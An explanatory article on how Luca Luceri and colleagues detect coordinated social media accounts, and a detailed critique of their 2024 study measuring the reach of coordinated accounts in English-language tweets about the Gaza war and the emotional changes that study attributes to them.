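# Luca Luceri and colleagues on how coordinated accounts affect ordinary users in the Gaza conflict

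## How Luceri's group learned to find coordinated accounts, 2019 to 2023

Researchers call a social media account coordinated when its posts resemble those of many other accounts so closely that it is unlikely to be acting independently. Some coordinated accounts belong to information operations, which are organised campaigns, often state-backed, that use groups of accounts to shape opinion, but similar posting alone does not prove deceit or state involvement. Luca Luceri, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), works mainly on detecting coordinated accounts. His staff page at USC's Information Sciences Institute, *Luca Luceri, Ph.D*, lists a doctorate from the University of Bern and a role co-leading INCAS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for tracking influence campaigns. In *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic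 Users*, Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) used tweets about the Gaza war to study whether coordinated accounts change what ordinary users do. They asked how far coordinated posts spread among organic users (everyone in the data whom their detection method did not flag), how contact between the two groups developed, and whether organic users wrote differently afterwards.

The Gaza study uses two tools from earlier work by Luceri and Ferrara: a set of ratios from 2019 for measuring how much ordinary users retweet and reply to suspect accounts, and a method from 2023 for identifying those accounts.

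### Four measures of reach

The ratios come from *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019), a study of bots, which are accounts run by software. The team collected nearly 2.6 million English-language tweets from about a million Twitter users around the US midterm elections of November 2018. To separate bots from humans, they used Botometer, an Indiana University tool that computes a score from about 1,200 features of an account, and counted every account with a score above 0.3 as a bot. Accounts above that threshold made up 21.1% of the total and produced 30.6% of the tweets.

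They then measured how much the humans interacted with the bots, using four formulas. The table gives each formula and its value for an invented example. In this example, humans post 300 original tweets, 500 retweets and 200 replies; 60 of the retweets are of bots' tweets and 10 of the replies are to bots. The bots post 80 tweets, and humans retweet 20 of these at least once.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
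|---|---|---|
| Retweet pervasiveness | human retweets of bot tweets ÷ all human retweets | 60 ÷ 500 = 12% |
| Reply rate | human replies to bot tweets ÷ all human replies | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
| Human-to-bot rate | human retweets of and replies to bots ÷ all human tweets, retweets and replies | 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% |
| Tweet success rate | bot tweets that a human retweeted at least once ÷ all bot tweets | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |

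The tweet success rate is the easiest of these to misread, because its denominator is the number of bot tweets rather than a measure of human activity. If all 60 retweets in the example had gone to a single bot tweet, retweet pervasiveness would still be 12%, but the success rate would fall to about 1%. One follower could keep it at 25% by retweeting 20 different bot tweets, so a high success rate does not mean that many people retweeted the bots. Luceri and colleagues also warned that the rate falls as bots tweet more.

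All four measures record only retweets and replies, so they miss users who read a bot's tweet without responding. They also don't show why people respond. In the 2018 data, conservative humans interacted with bots from their own side far more than liberal humans did, but the paper left open whether conservative bots had a better strategy or conservative users were worse at recognising them.

Dey and colleagues kept the four ratios but applied them to coordinated accounts instead of bots. They also changed the success rate, perhaps unintentionally. Their printed formula counts tweets that organic users retweeted more than once, whereas the 2019 formula required only one retweet. If five of the 20 successful tweets in the invented example had been retweeted only once, the newer formula would give a rate of 19% instead of 25%.

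### From single accounts to resemblances

Botometer scores accounts one at a time and looks for signs of automation. Information operations also employ people, though, and a paid human operator's account can look quite ordinary until someone compares it with its colleagues' accounts. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, built their method on that comparison. Their premise is that genuine users act independently and so resemble one another only a little. They looked for unexpected resemblance in five behavioral traces, or kinds of action that one can compare across accounts:

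- Co-retweet: retweeting the same tweets.
- Co-URL: sharing the same links.
- Hashtag sequence: using the same hashtags in the same order.
- Fast retweet: retweeting the same users very soon after they post.
- Text similarity: writing tweets with closely similar wording.

They also tried synchronised posting times, and dropped them because they did little to pick out the accounts in known operations.

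For every trace except text, the next step turns each account into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per item. For co-URL, the items are links, and each entry is the number of times the account shared that link, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer links. This weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), comes from text search. A later paper that Luceri co-wrote, *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026), gives the weight as ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts, a news story that 500 shared would have a weight of about 1.1, and a blog post that four shared, about 5.5.

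The similarity of two accounts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions and 0 for accounts with nothing in common. Suppose account A in the invented set shared the news story and the blog post, account B shared the news story and a different, equally obscure post, and account C shared only the same blog post as A. The similarity of A and B is 0.04, while that of A and C is 0.98. A and B score low because half of all users shared the news story, so having it in common is almost no evidence of coordination.

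The method handles text separately because two people seldom write identical tweets. A language model converts each tweet of at least four words into a vector, and the method links two accounts if a tweet from one has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a tweet from the other.

Each trace thus yields a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose links join accounts with similar traces. Luceri and colleagues tried several ways of combining the five networks. The simplest worked best, linking two accounts in the fused network if any of the five networks links them. They fused the networks because operations differ in their habits. As Luceri told Chan in *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science*, campaigns from Cuba and Venezuela relied heavily on co-retweeting and Russian ones much less, so a detector based only on co-retweets would do well on the Cuban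 and Venezuelan campaigns and badly on the Russian ones. Coverage also varied by trace in the China data, where the fast-retweet network contained 12% of the operation's accounts, the co-URL network 77%, and the fused network 84%.

### Why many weak links beat one strong link

Earlier researchers had mostly deleted every link below a high similarity threshold and treated the accounts that still had links as coordinated. The 2023 method instead scores every account and prunes those with low scores. The score is eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account linked to many well-linked accounts. Formally, an account's score is the sum of its neighbours' scores divided by a constant that is the same for the whole network.

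In an invented example, thirty accounts each have a similarity of 0.3 to all the others in the group, while two other accounts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and none to anyone else. A filter that keeps only links above 0.9 finds the pair and discards the thirty. Filtering by centrality keeps the thirty instead, because each of them scores about 0.18 and the pair scores zero when the scores are scaled so that their squares sum to one. The pair may well be two friends with the same tastes. Friendship is a less likely explanation for thirty accounts that all resemble one another, a pattern that operations running many accounts tend to leave.

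The results confirmed this. Luceri and colleagues tuned both approaches as well as they could. Pruning by centrality had an average precision (the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation) 0.42 higher than the other approach, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a similar share of the operations' accounts. Accounting for link strength when computing centrality on the fused network did not improve the results further.

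The scoring in the invented case can be misleading, because a small operation with no ties to the largest cluster would also score zero, and a large crowd of sincere activists who share the same links and slogans would score high.

### The test on known operations

To test the method, the group needed accounts that had already been classified. Twitter had published tweets from accounts that it had suspended and attributed to information operations. Luceri and colleagues used 49 million tweets from these operations, which they sorted into six groups by country: China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt combined with the United Arab Emirates. For comparison, they selected ordinary users who had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

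The unsupervised version, which needs no labelled examples to produce its scores, reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76 on the fused network. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen operation account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary user. An AUC of 0.83 means the method ranks about 83 of 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of the operation's accounts that the method catches. It is low if either is low. For example, a hypothetical precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.66 would give an F1 of 0.76.

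The averages hide a good deal of variation between countries:

| Operations from | Best single trace (AUC) | Fused network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba | co-retweet, 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Russia | co-URL, 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | co-URL, 0.90 | 0.88 |
| China | co-URL, 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Iran | co-retweet and text similarity, 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Egypt and UAE | hashtag sequence, 0.84 | 0.70 |

The fused network beat the best single trace only for Cuba, and it did clearly worse for Egypt and the UAE. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing in advance which trace an operation will leave, which nobody knows in a new conflict.

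For anyone who wants few false accusations, the paper recommends flagging only accounts with a centrality above 0.01. This gave a precision above 99% and kept the average AUC above 0.70, but a strict cut misses more operation accounts. If that AUC describes the flagged/not-flagged verdicts, it is the average of the share of operation accounts caught and the share of ordinary users left unflagged. With almost no false alarms, an AUC of 0.70 would then mean that the cut caught only about four in ten operation accounts. The precision above 0.95 in the paper's abstract belongs to a different, supervised model, which the group trained on accounts with known labels. Dey and colleagues used the unsupervised method.

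### How far to trust the flags

Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that their labels came from Twitter, which never explained exactly how it had identified the operations, and that the five traces do not cover every way of coordinating. They also say the method will sometimes flag genuine accounts, and advise using it as one tool among several. They concede that the ordinary users and the operation accounts may have formed separate networks only because they posted different amounts.

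This last limit looks serious. The ordinary users came from an existing dataset by Alexander Nwala and colleagues, who had compiled at most 100 tweets from each user during an operation, while Twitter's archive held the full history of every operation account. For Cuba, the paper's totals work out to roughly 9,500 tweets per operation account and 47 per ordinary user. Silva and colleagues later shuffled the hashtags in a Cuban dataset at random among accounts, keeping each account's activity the same. Even without coordination, the median similarity between equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500, so high activity alone can make accounts look alike. The Cuban result seems to hold up despite this problem, since most versions of Silva's method, which corrects for activity and for the popularity of items, still reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 there.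 On one of the Iranian operations, however, six of the eight versions did worse than chance.

Fusing the networks can also produce too many links. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) tried the 2023 method on 26 labelled campaigns with a somewhat different set of traces. They counted any similarity above zero as a link, and in every fused network at least 60% of all possible pairs were linked. In networks that dense, centrality is little help in identifying which accounts are coordinating, and they turned to another method. Luceri's later paper, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), adds a stricter option that deletes weak links before pruning by centrality, to reduce false positives. The 2023 paper had found no substantial benefit in combining the two steps.

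This matters more in the Gaza data, which has no labels to check against. Dey and colleagues flagged the accounts with the highest 5% of centrality scores there. A percentage cutoff always flags some accounts, whether or not anybody is coordinating, and the 99% precision was measured with a different cutoff on different data. Finding a tight cluster would not prove coordination either. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, searched networks from 26 labelled operations and found unusually dense groups in almost all of them, but in many cases the group did not match the operation.

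### Interacting is not coordinating

In 2025 Luceri distinguished between accounts interacting and accounts coordinating, which helps in reading the Gaza study. Another team had reported in 2023 that the information operations of thirteen states were deliberately interacting with one another. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, with Luceri as senior colleague, tested that claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) by comparing the operations' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed similar topics at the same time. Accounts from the Egyptian–Emirati and Qatari operations did retweet each other, for instance, but no more than expected from the comparison with ordinary users (p = 0.49). None of the pairs of states showed statistically significant coordination. Luceri said in USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025) that "you can have people from different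 states talking to each other" without this implying that they coordinate.

Interaction here means direct contact, in which one account retweets or answers another. Coordination usually appears as similarity between accounts, which may never contact each other directly. Pantè and colleagues accept that accounts can also collude by boosting each other directly, but they infer this only when the accounts interact more than ordinary users do.

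The Gaza study first uses similarity to identify coordinated accounts, then uses retweets and replies to measure organic users' contact with them. Retweets are used in both steps. Someone who sincerely and repeatedly retweets the same posts as many other people leaves the same co-retweet trace as a hired account, and none of the five traces shows motive.

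## The 2024 Gaza study: how far coordinated posts reached

Dey and colleagues collected 3,584,175 tweets from 1 September to 1 November 2023, starting five weeks before the war broke out on 7 October. They selected tweets using a hand-made list of English, Arabic and Hebrew keywords, such as Gaza, West Bank, Jerusalem, bombs and missiles, and dropped those containing terms such as FIFA or #football, which pointed to other subjects. The tweets were in 57 languages, but the team analysed only the 93% in English. Arabic accounted for 6.71%, or about 240,000 tweets, and Hebrew for 0.04%, fewer than 1,500. The results therefore describe the English-language conversation about the war and offer little evidence of what people in Gaza or Israel wrote in their own languages.

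Retweets make up 88% of the English data, with 2,935,621 posts. The rest are 206,663 replies, 150,997 original tweets and 40,001 quotes (retweets with a comment added). The dataset includes roughly 1.33 million users, so the average user appears in it only two or three times.

### Which accounts the study flagged

The team compared accounts on the five traces of the 2023 method, counting a retweet as fast if it came within a minute of the original. They then used the 5% cutoff on centrality to identify 1,034 coordinated accounts. If 1,034 is 5%, they ranked about 20,700 accounts, fewer than 2% of the users in the data. Most of the others were presumably left out because they posted too little to resemble any other account, but the team doesn't explain this step.

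A percentage cutoff can flag too few accounts as well as too many. If 3,000 of the 20,700 accounts had been coordinating, the cutoff would have left almost 2,000 of them among the organic users. This affects measured reach because accounts in an operation often retweet one another. The study would have counted an unflagged member's retweet of a flagged account as an ordinary user spreading coordinated content. For comparison, in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a far stricter cutoff on 4.5 million tweets about the same war and flagged 541 accounts.

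The war itself may also have made independent users look alike. After 7 October, many people were following the same events, and many of them probably retweeted the same breaking news within minutes. Iannucci and colleagues argue that similarity within a group is evidence of coordination only if chance and expected behaviour cannot explain it. One of their baselines accounts for breaking news by redrawing the time of each account's action from the times when any account acted on the same item. Two users then no longer look suspicious just because they both reacted during the rush. Dey and colleagues did not compare their accounts with such a baseline.

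Luceri and colleagues examined 100 of the flagged accounts by hand. Sixty-two no longer existed because their owners had deleted them or Twitter had suspended them, and another nine had made their tweets private. Sixty-eight had fewer than 2,000 followers, and 32 had posted more than 100,000 times. The researchers do not say whether they chose the 100 at random. If they did, probably between 52% and 71% of all 1,034 flagged accounts had been deleted or suspended.

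Ordinary accounts disappear too, and the team did not report checking how many organic users' accounts had done so. Two earlier studies give a rough idea of the normal rate. In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) followed almost 15 million accounts that tweeted about the invasion of Ukraine between 22 February and 28 April 2022. By 23 May, Twitter had suspended 288,723 of them, or 1.9%. This count leaves out accounts that their owners deleted.

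*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) reports a much higher figure because it counts every kind of loss. Elmas took a random sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, tried to collect them again in October 2021, and could still find tweets from only 63% of the accounts. The missing 37% would include private accounts, so it should be compared with the 71 Gaza accounts that were gone or private. The accounts in Elmas's sample also had between 10 and 22 months to disappear, while the Gaza accounts had less than nine months before the Gaza paper appeared in May 2024. The flagged accounts do seem to have disappeared unusually often.

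It is less clear why the 62 accounts disappeared. In November 2023, the news agency IANS reported that X (formerly Twitter) said it had acted on more than 375,000 accounts in connection with the war. The company's reasons included coordinated engagement, but also duplicate content and hashtag spam, so the 62 could easily include a spammer acting alone.

The 32 very busy accounts raise a different doubt, because accounts can look similar just from posting a lot. In Silva and colleagues' Cuban data, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The 100,000-post figure covers an account's whole history, so it doesn't show how active these accounts were in the Gaza data, but anyone who posts that much is likely to overlap with other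 heavy posters.

### The four measures, beside those for bots in 2018

Dey and colleagues measured reach with the four ratios from the 2019 study of bots. The table compares their results with those Luceri and colleagues found around the 2018 US midterm elections.

| Measure | Coordinated accounts, Gaza 2023 | Liberal bots, US 2018 | Conservative bots, US 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet pervasiveness | 10.51% | 14.1% | 25.6% |
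| Reply rate | 10.62% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Share of all activity | 9.87% | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| Tweet success rate | 36.58% | 35.3% | 35.0% |

Dey and colleagues describe their retweet and reply figures as lower than those in the 2019 paper and the other two as comparable. (Here they cite a book chapter on cyberbullying, evidently by mistake.) The description fits retweet pervasiveness, which was lower than for either group of bots, and the success rate, which was similar. But the reply rate was more than twice that of the liberal bots, and the share of all activity was below both earlier figures and less than half that of the conservative bots.

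Even the success rates are not quite comparable, because the Gaza formula leaves out tweets with exactly one retweet. If the team applied the formula as printed, the coordinated accounts did better than the table shows, since some of their other tweets probably had one.

The paper also concludes from these figures that organic users replied to coordinated accounts slightly more often than they retweeted them. This confuses percentages with counts. The data contain 14 times as many retweets as replies, so the two percentages come to about 308,500 retweets and 21,900 replies. Many of the replies may also have been arguing with the coordinated accounts.

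A more basic difference between the studies is how common the suspect accounts were. The 2019 team compared liberal humans with liberal bots and conservative humans with conservative bots. From their user counts, bots made up 17.5% of the accounts they classified as liberal and 28.7% of those they classified as conservative. On both sides, the bots' share of human retweets was a little smaller than their share of accounts. In the Gaza data, the coordinated accounts were 0.08% of users. If they did attract 10.51% of organic retweets, that was about 135 times their share of accounts, although two-thirds of those the team checked had fewer than 2,000 followers. A few of the 1,034 accounts might have been popular enough to explain this, or the 10.51% might be a share of something else.

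### A tenth of the network?

Dey and colleagues found 1,766 organic users who retweeted or replied to a coordinated account and 1,326,695 who never did. Those 1,766 users are 0.13% of organic users, and fewer than two for each coordinated account. These counts don't support the statement in their list of findings that coordinated users spread their messages "through at least a tenth of the network".

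The "tenth" seems to come from retweet pervasiveness, which the printed formula defines as a share of all organic users' retweets. If the formula is taken literally and organic users made nearly all of the 2.94 million retweets in the English data, 10.51% is about 308,500 retweets. The 1,766 users must then have retweeted coordinated accounts an average of about 175 times each. Subtracting the coordinated accounts' own retweets from the total lowers this only a little. Even if each of those accounts had made 240 retweets, the average would still be 160. By comparison, the average user in the dataset made about two retweets altogether.

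Users could plausibly retweet this much, since three retweets a day for two months would be enough. But 1,766 users who retweet the same thousand accounts that heavily would probably share many of the same tweets, and the detection method uses this co-retweet pattern to identify coordination. Some of these users might therefore be coordinated accounts that fell below the 5% cutoff, in which case part of the measured reach would be coordinated accounts retweeting each other.

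The team may instead have computed the percentages only over the activity of the 1,766 users. In that case, 10.51% of what these users retweeted came from coordinated accounts, and none of them need have been unusually active. A user with 20 retweets in the data would have taken about two of them from coordinated accounts. This would make the figures much easier to believe, but it doesn't match the formula.

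It is unclear from the paper which denominator the team used, and the remaining ratios don't help much. The share of all activity (9.87%) is consistent with the retweet and reply figures if retweets and replies make up 93% or 94% of organic activity. They make up 94% of the English data as a whole, which fits the literal formula, but the 1,766 users may well have had a similar proportion of retweets and replies.

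The choice of denominator hardly matters for the claim about the network, because the share of users who spread the coordinated accounts' messages was not a tenth in either case. If the denominator was every organic user's retweets, a tenth of those retweets were of coordinated accounts, but one user in 750 made all of that tenth. If it was only the retweets made by the 1,766 users, coordinated accounts supplied a tenth of what a very small group passed on. The count of 1,766 might be wrong, or might describe a narrower group than the text says, but then the published figures cannot show how many people took part.

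A small, loyal following could also produce the 36.58% success rate. Far more than 1,766 people could still have seen the posts.

### Did contact lead to more contact?

The second part of the study follows organic users after their first, second and third interaction with a coordinated account. At each step, the team calculated the average share of a user's interactions that went to coordinated accounts. This share rose from step to step, while the share of interactions that organic users had with one another fell. The team repeated the calculation for the day, three days and week after each step. Within a week of the third interaction, more than 40% of organic users' interactions were with coordinated accounts. Dey and colleagues suggest that organic users "may be attracted to the content" and so keep interacting with these accounts.

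The 40% and the 9.87% in the table are different kinds of average, so comparing them doesn't show that contact had quadrupled. The 9.87% pools everybody's actions, so busy users count for more. The 40% gives each user equal weight, so a person whose only recorded interaction that week was one retweet of a coordinated account enters the average at 100%. Both figures also cover only tweets that matched the study's keywords, so someone who tweeted mostly about other subjects that week could still be counted at 100%.

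A change in the mix of users between the first and third steps could explain the rise more simply than attraction. In an invented population of 2,000 users, each user performs ten actions and never changes their habits. Half of them direct 5% of their actions to coordinated accounts, and the other half direct 50%. The table shows how many users from each half can be expected to reach each step, and the average share of actions that all users reaching that step direct to coordinated accounts.

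| Interactions with coordinated accounts | Users with the 5% habit | Users with the 50% habit | Average habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27.5% |
| At least one | 401 | 999 | 37% |
| At least two | 86 | 989 | 46% |
| At least three | 12 | 945 | 49% |

The share climbs from 37% to 49% even though no user changed. Most of the users with the 5% habit never reached a third interaction, so the average at that step comes almost entirely from people who were keen on the coordinated accounts from the start. An analyst who compared the users at each step might wrongly conclude that each contact made the next more likely.

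Dey and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,766 users reached a third interaction, or whether they restricted the earlier steps to those users. Following the same users through all three steps would have removed this problem, but timing could still have affected the results. A user's third interaction always comes later than the first, and the number of tweets jumped after 7 October. If coordinated accounts became a larger part of the conversation once the war began, organic users would have encountered them more often even if earlier contact had no effect.

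The study also defines the observation period differently after the third interaction. After the first and second, the period ends when the user next interacts with a coordinated account. After the third, it has no such cutoff, and in the main comparison it runs to the end of the data on 1 November. This difference can create or hide a rise without any change in behaviour.

Suppose a user directs every fourth action at a coordinated account. The three actions between the first and second of these interactions all go to organic users, so the share going to coordinated accounts is 0%. If the analyst also counts the interaction that closes the period, the share is one in four, or 25%. Counting the opening interaction as well makes it two in five, or 40%. The period after the third interaction covers many cycles, so its share is about 25%. A user whose behavior never changes can therefore show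 a rise, no change or a fall, depending on whether the analyst counts the interactions at the two ends of the earlier periods. The paper's worked example, with interactions at 11:00 and 11:58, counts everything "between" those times but doesn't specify whether that includes the two interactions themselves.

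## The 2024 Gaza study: whether users' emotions changed

The third part of the study compares what organic users wrote before and after each of their first three interactions with coordinated accounts. Dey and colleagues used only original tweets, not retweets, which repeat someone else's words. A language model scored each tweet for 11 emotions: anticipation, joy, love, optimism, surprise, trust, anger, disgust, fear, pessimism and sadness. Each score is a probability between 0 and 1, and a tweet can score high on several emotions.

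The team used these scores to calculate emotion deltas, the average score after an interaction minus the average before it, over one day, three days and a week. In an invented example, a user whose tweets averaged 0.20 for sadness in the three days before a third interaction and 0.28 in the three days after would have a three-day sadness delta of 0.08.

### How well the model recognises emotions

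Chochlakis, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Label Correlations in a Multi-label Setting*, built the model on BERT, an older language model that turns text into vectors. They put the emotion names before the tweet. BERT processes both together, so its vector for each emotion word depends on the tweet. A small neural network then converts each vector into a probability for that emotion.

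The tweets for training and testing came from *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, by Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018). The researchers collected nearly 11,000 English tweets from 2016 and 2017, mainly by searching for words such as "angry" and "frustrated", and asked crowdworkers which emotions the writer was feeling. Typically seven people judged each tweet, and an emotion counted as present if at least two of them chose it. Agreement between the judges was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it rose to 0.40 for anger, fear, joy and sadness.

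On the English test tweets, the main version of the model had a Jaccard score of 0.61. This score is the number of emotions that both the model and the annotators assigned to a tweet, divided by the number that either assigned, averaged over all tweets. If the annotators chose anger and disgust and the model chose anger and fear, the score for that tweet would be 1/3. The macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 11 emotions, was 0.58.

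The model is much worse at detecting some emotions than others, according to the scores on the team's code page, *Demux-MEmo*. The table lists these scores with the share of English tweets that carried each label. The last column, calculated from those shares, is roughly the F1 of a baseline that assigns the emotion to every tweet.

| Emotion | Tweets with the label | Model's F1 | F1 if every tweet got the label |
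|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Disgust | 36.6% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Optimism | 31.3% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Fear | 16.8% | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Sadness | 29.4% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Love | 12.3% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Pessimism | 11.6% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Trust | 5.0% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The model does reasonably well on fear and sadness. It does not do well on pessimism, which the Gaza paper lists first among the emotions that rose, and on trust it is barely better than a useless model.

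A model that is often wrong about single tweets can still detect a small shift in an average, because random errors cancel out over enough tweets. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, found that average emotion scores for text on an online platform correlated strongly with the feelings people reported, and that the two also changed together from day to day. They measured the mood of a whole community, though, while a delta for one user may rest on a handful of tweets.

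Errors that differ between "before" and "after" are a bigger problem, because they do not cancel out. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) calls errors in an outcome systematic when they are correlated with the factor whose effect researchers want to estimate. The war could easily have caused such errors. As an invented example, suppose the model gives factual tweets about bombing an average fear score of 0.6 and all other tweets 0.2, whatever their writers feel. A user who goes from writing 20% of their tweets about bombing to 30% would then show a fear delta of 0.04, even if they were no more afraid. The model was trained on tweets written six or seven years before this war, and neither team reports testing it on tweets about Gaza.

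### What the study found

Dey and colleagues first compared the two groups' tweets and found that coordinated accounts expressed less love, optimism and other positive emotions than organic users, and more anger and disgust. As evidence that positive emotions were lower, they note that coordinated accounts' scores ranged only from 0 to 0.5 for love and from 0 to 0.8 for optimism. This is weak evidence, because a small group will usually have a narrower range than a group a thousand times its size. The team's significance tests don't have this problem, since they compare the ranks of all the scores.

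The model may also be more accurate for one group than the other. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) tested emotion classifiers on posts whose writers had labelled their own gender and emotions, and found that the classifiers missed more of the emotions men expressed. If different kinds of people were writing from the coordinated accounts and the organic ones, part of the gap between the groups could come from the model's errors. The deltas are less affected because they compare users with themselves.

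The anger result may depend on which accounts researchers flag as coordinated. Elmas and colleagues used a stricter cutoff and a different emotion model. Compared with other users, eight of their 11 coordinated groups had a lower median anger score, and eight had a higher fear score.

After the third interaction, most negative emotions rose in organic users' own tweets. Luceri and colleagues single out pessimism, sadness and fear. Positive emotions fell, but many of those changes were not significant. Results were similar after the first and second interactions, and more of the changes were significant over longer windows. Longer windows contain more tweets, which makes any given change easier to detect, so this doesn't show that the effect grew. Trust fell over one and three days after the second interaction but not over a week. That result deserves little weight because the model detects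 trust so badly.

Anger followed a different pattern. It was lower in the three days after the third interaction than before it, but higher over the full week after it. The same was true for the first two interactions.

The paper plots these changes, but its text gives only their significance levels, not their sizes. With enough data, a tiny change can be highly significant. *The emotional effect of terrorism*, which compared 7.6 million tweets from the three days before and after terrorist attacks, found a highly significant rise in the average sadness score, from 0.059 to 0.061. In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared users of the social network Bluesky who had engaged with its News feed with users who had not. Differences in both depressive language and sad words had p-values below 0.001, but the first difference was large (0.86 standard deviations)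 and the second was hardly noticeable (0.09). The p-values alone therefore don't show whether the changes in the Gaza study were large or small.

### Before and after a war

Luceri and colleagues write in the paper's title that coordinated activity "modulates" organic users' emotions, and they list "significant emotional and psychological effects" among their findings. They are more cautious in parts of the conclusion, where they write of "potential effects" and recommend further research into how users change after interactions. Only the cautious wording fits the design, because the deltas show only that users' tweets changed after contact, which could have happened for at least two reasons other than the contact itself.

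One is the war. For a user whose third interaction was on 10 October, the week before includes four days of peace, and the week after is all war. That user's tweets would probably have become sadder and more fearful without any contact with coordinated accounts. The study of terrorist attacks found that fear, anger, sadness and disgust rose within three days, with fear rising the most. *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026) reports that negative posts increased when this war began, both in groups hostile to Israel and in groups hostile to Palestinians, and increased again in the anti-Israel groups when Israel invaded Gaza around 28 October. Leaving out every interaction before 14 October would have kept peacetime out of the one-week windows, but it would not have kept out the invasion. Dey and colleagues do not report checking their results this way.

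The other reason is that users chose when to interact. Someone upset by the news will probably read more about the war, retweet more accounts and write more unhappy tweets. In that case the distress leads to the contact, and the deltas would look much the same.

A study of corrections on X shows how a comparison group helps. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed users for four weeks before and after a Community Note, a correction written by other users, appeared under one of their posts. They matched these posts with others whose proposed notes never appeared, and gave each uncorrected post a made-up correction date. Users in both groups were posting more in the run-up to the correction date. The team points out that a note can appear only after someone has posted, so centring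 the data on notes picks out busy periods. Centring on interactions has a similar effect, since people retweet and reply while they are following the news. Relative to the matched users, corrected users changed their number of posts by −0.1% after the first correction (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%).

The same reasoning applies to emotions. In an invented example, the average sadness score rises by 0.06 after users interact with coordinated accounts, while it rises by 0.05 over about the same dates among similar users who never did. Only the remaining 0.01 could be due to the contact, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

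Pal and colleagues did something similar on Bluesky. They assigned placebo dates, spread over time like the real ones, to users who had never engaged with the News feed, and compared them with users who had engaged with it and had similar earlier activity and language. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as a worry that makes someone look for news, but the comparison does account for events that affect everyone. Dey and colleagues could have drawn a comparison group from the many users in their data who never interacted with a coordinated account.

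### How many tests, and how many people

The paper tests eleven emotions across three interaction steps and three time windows, which makes up to 99 combinations, and it mentions no correction for multiple testing. If no emotion had changed, a threshold of p < 0.01 would produce about one false positive in 99 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0001. Elmas and colleagues applied it to 66 comparisons of emotions, and in two of their groups a rise in fear with a p-value below 0.001 failed the corrected threshold. The Gaza paper marks results only as below 0.01 or below 0.001, so readers cannot tell which would have passed.

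Multiple testing can't explain all of the study's significant results, because there are far more of them than the one false positive expected by chance. Most of those for the negative emotions also point the same way. But agreement between the time windows is weaker support than it looks, because the three-day window includes the one-day window, and the week includes both.

A more serious problem is that one person's tweets tend to resemble each other, while the Mann–Whitney test, which the team used, assumes that observations are independent. The paper describes averaging "across all tweets and users", so it is unclear whether the tests treated each tweet or each user as an observation. If they used tweets, a few prolific users could make a result look far more certain than it is. For example, if 20 users each wrote 50 tweets, and the scores of any two tweets by the same user had a correlation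 of 0.2, those 1,000 tweets would estimate an average only as precisely as about 93 independent ones. Elmas and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each user's scores before testing, and Chuai and colleagues by using standard errors that allow for repeated observations of an account.

### Did users split over anger?

Dey and colleagues plotted the three-day change in users' anger after each interaction with coordinated accounts and saw three groups, one angrier than before, one calmer and one in between. The extremes became more pronounced with repeated interactions. The researchers suggest that this contact made some people angrier and perhaps desensitised others.

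Chance could also produce three groups if users wrote few tweets, which they probably did. The English data contain about one original tweet for every nine users. The users who interacted with coordinated accounts were presumably more active. But even if they made 175 retweets each, as the paper's printed formula implies, and wrote the usual one original tweet for every 19 retweets, they would have written only about nine each in two months. Many three-day windows would then contain one tweet or none.

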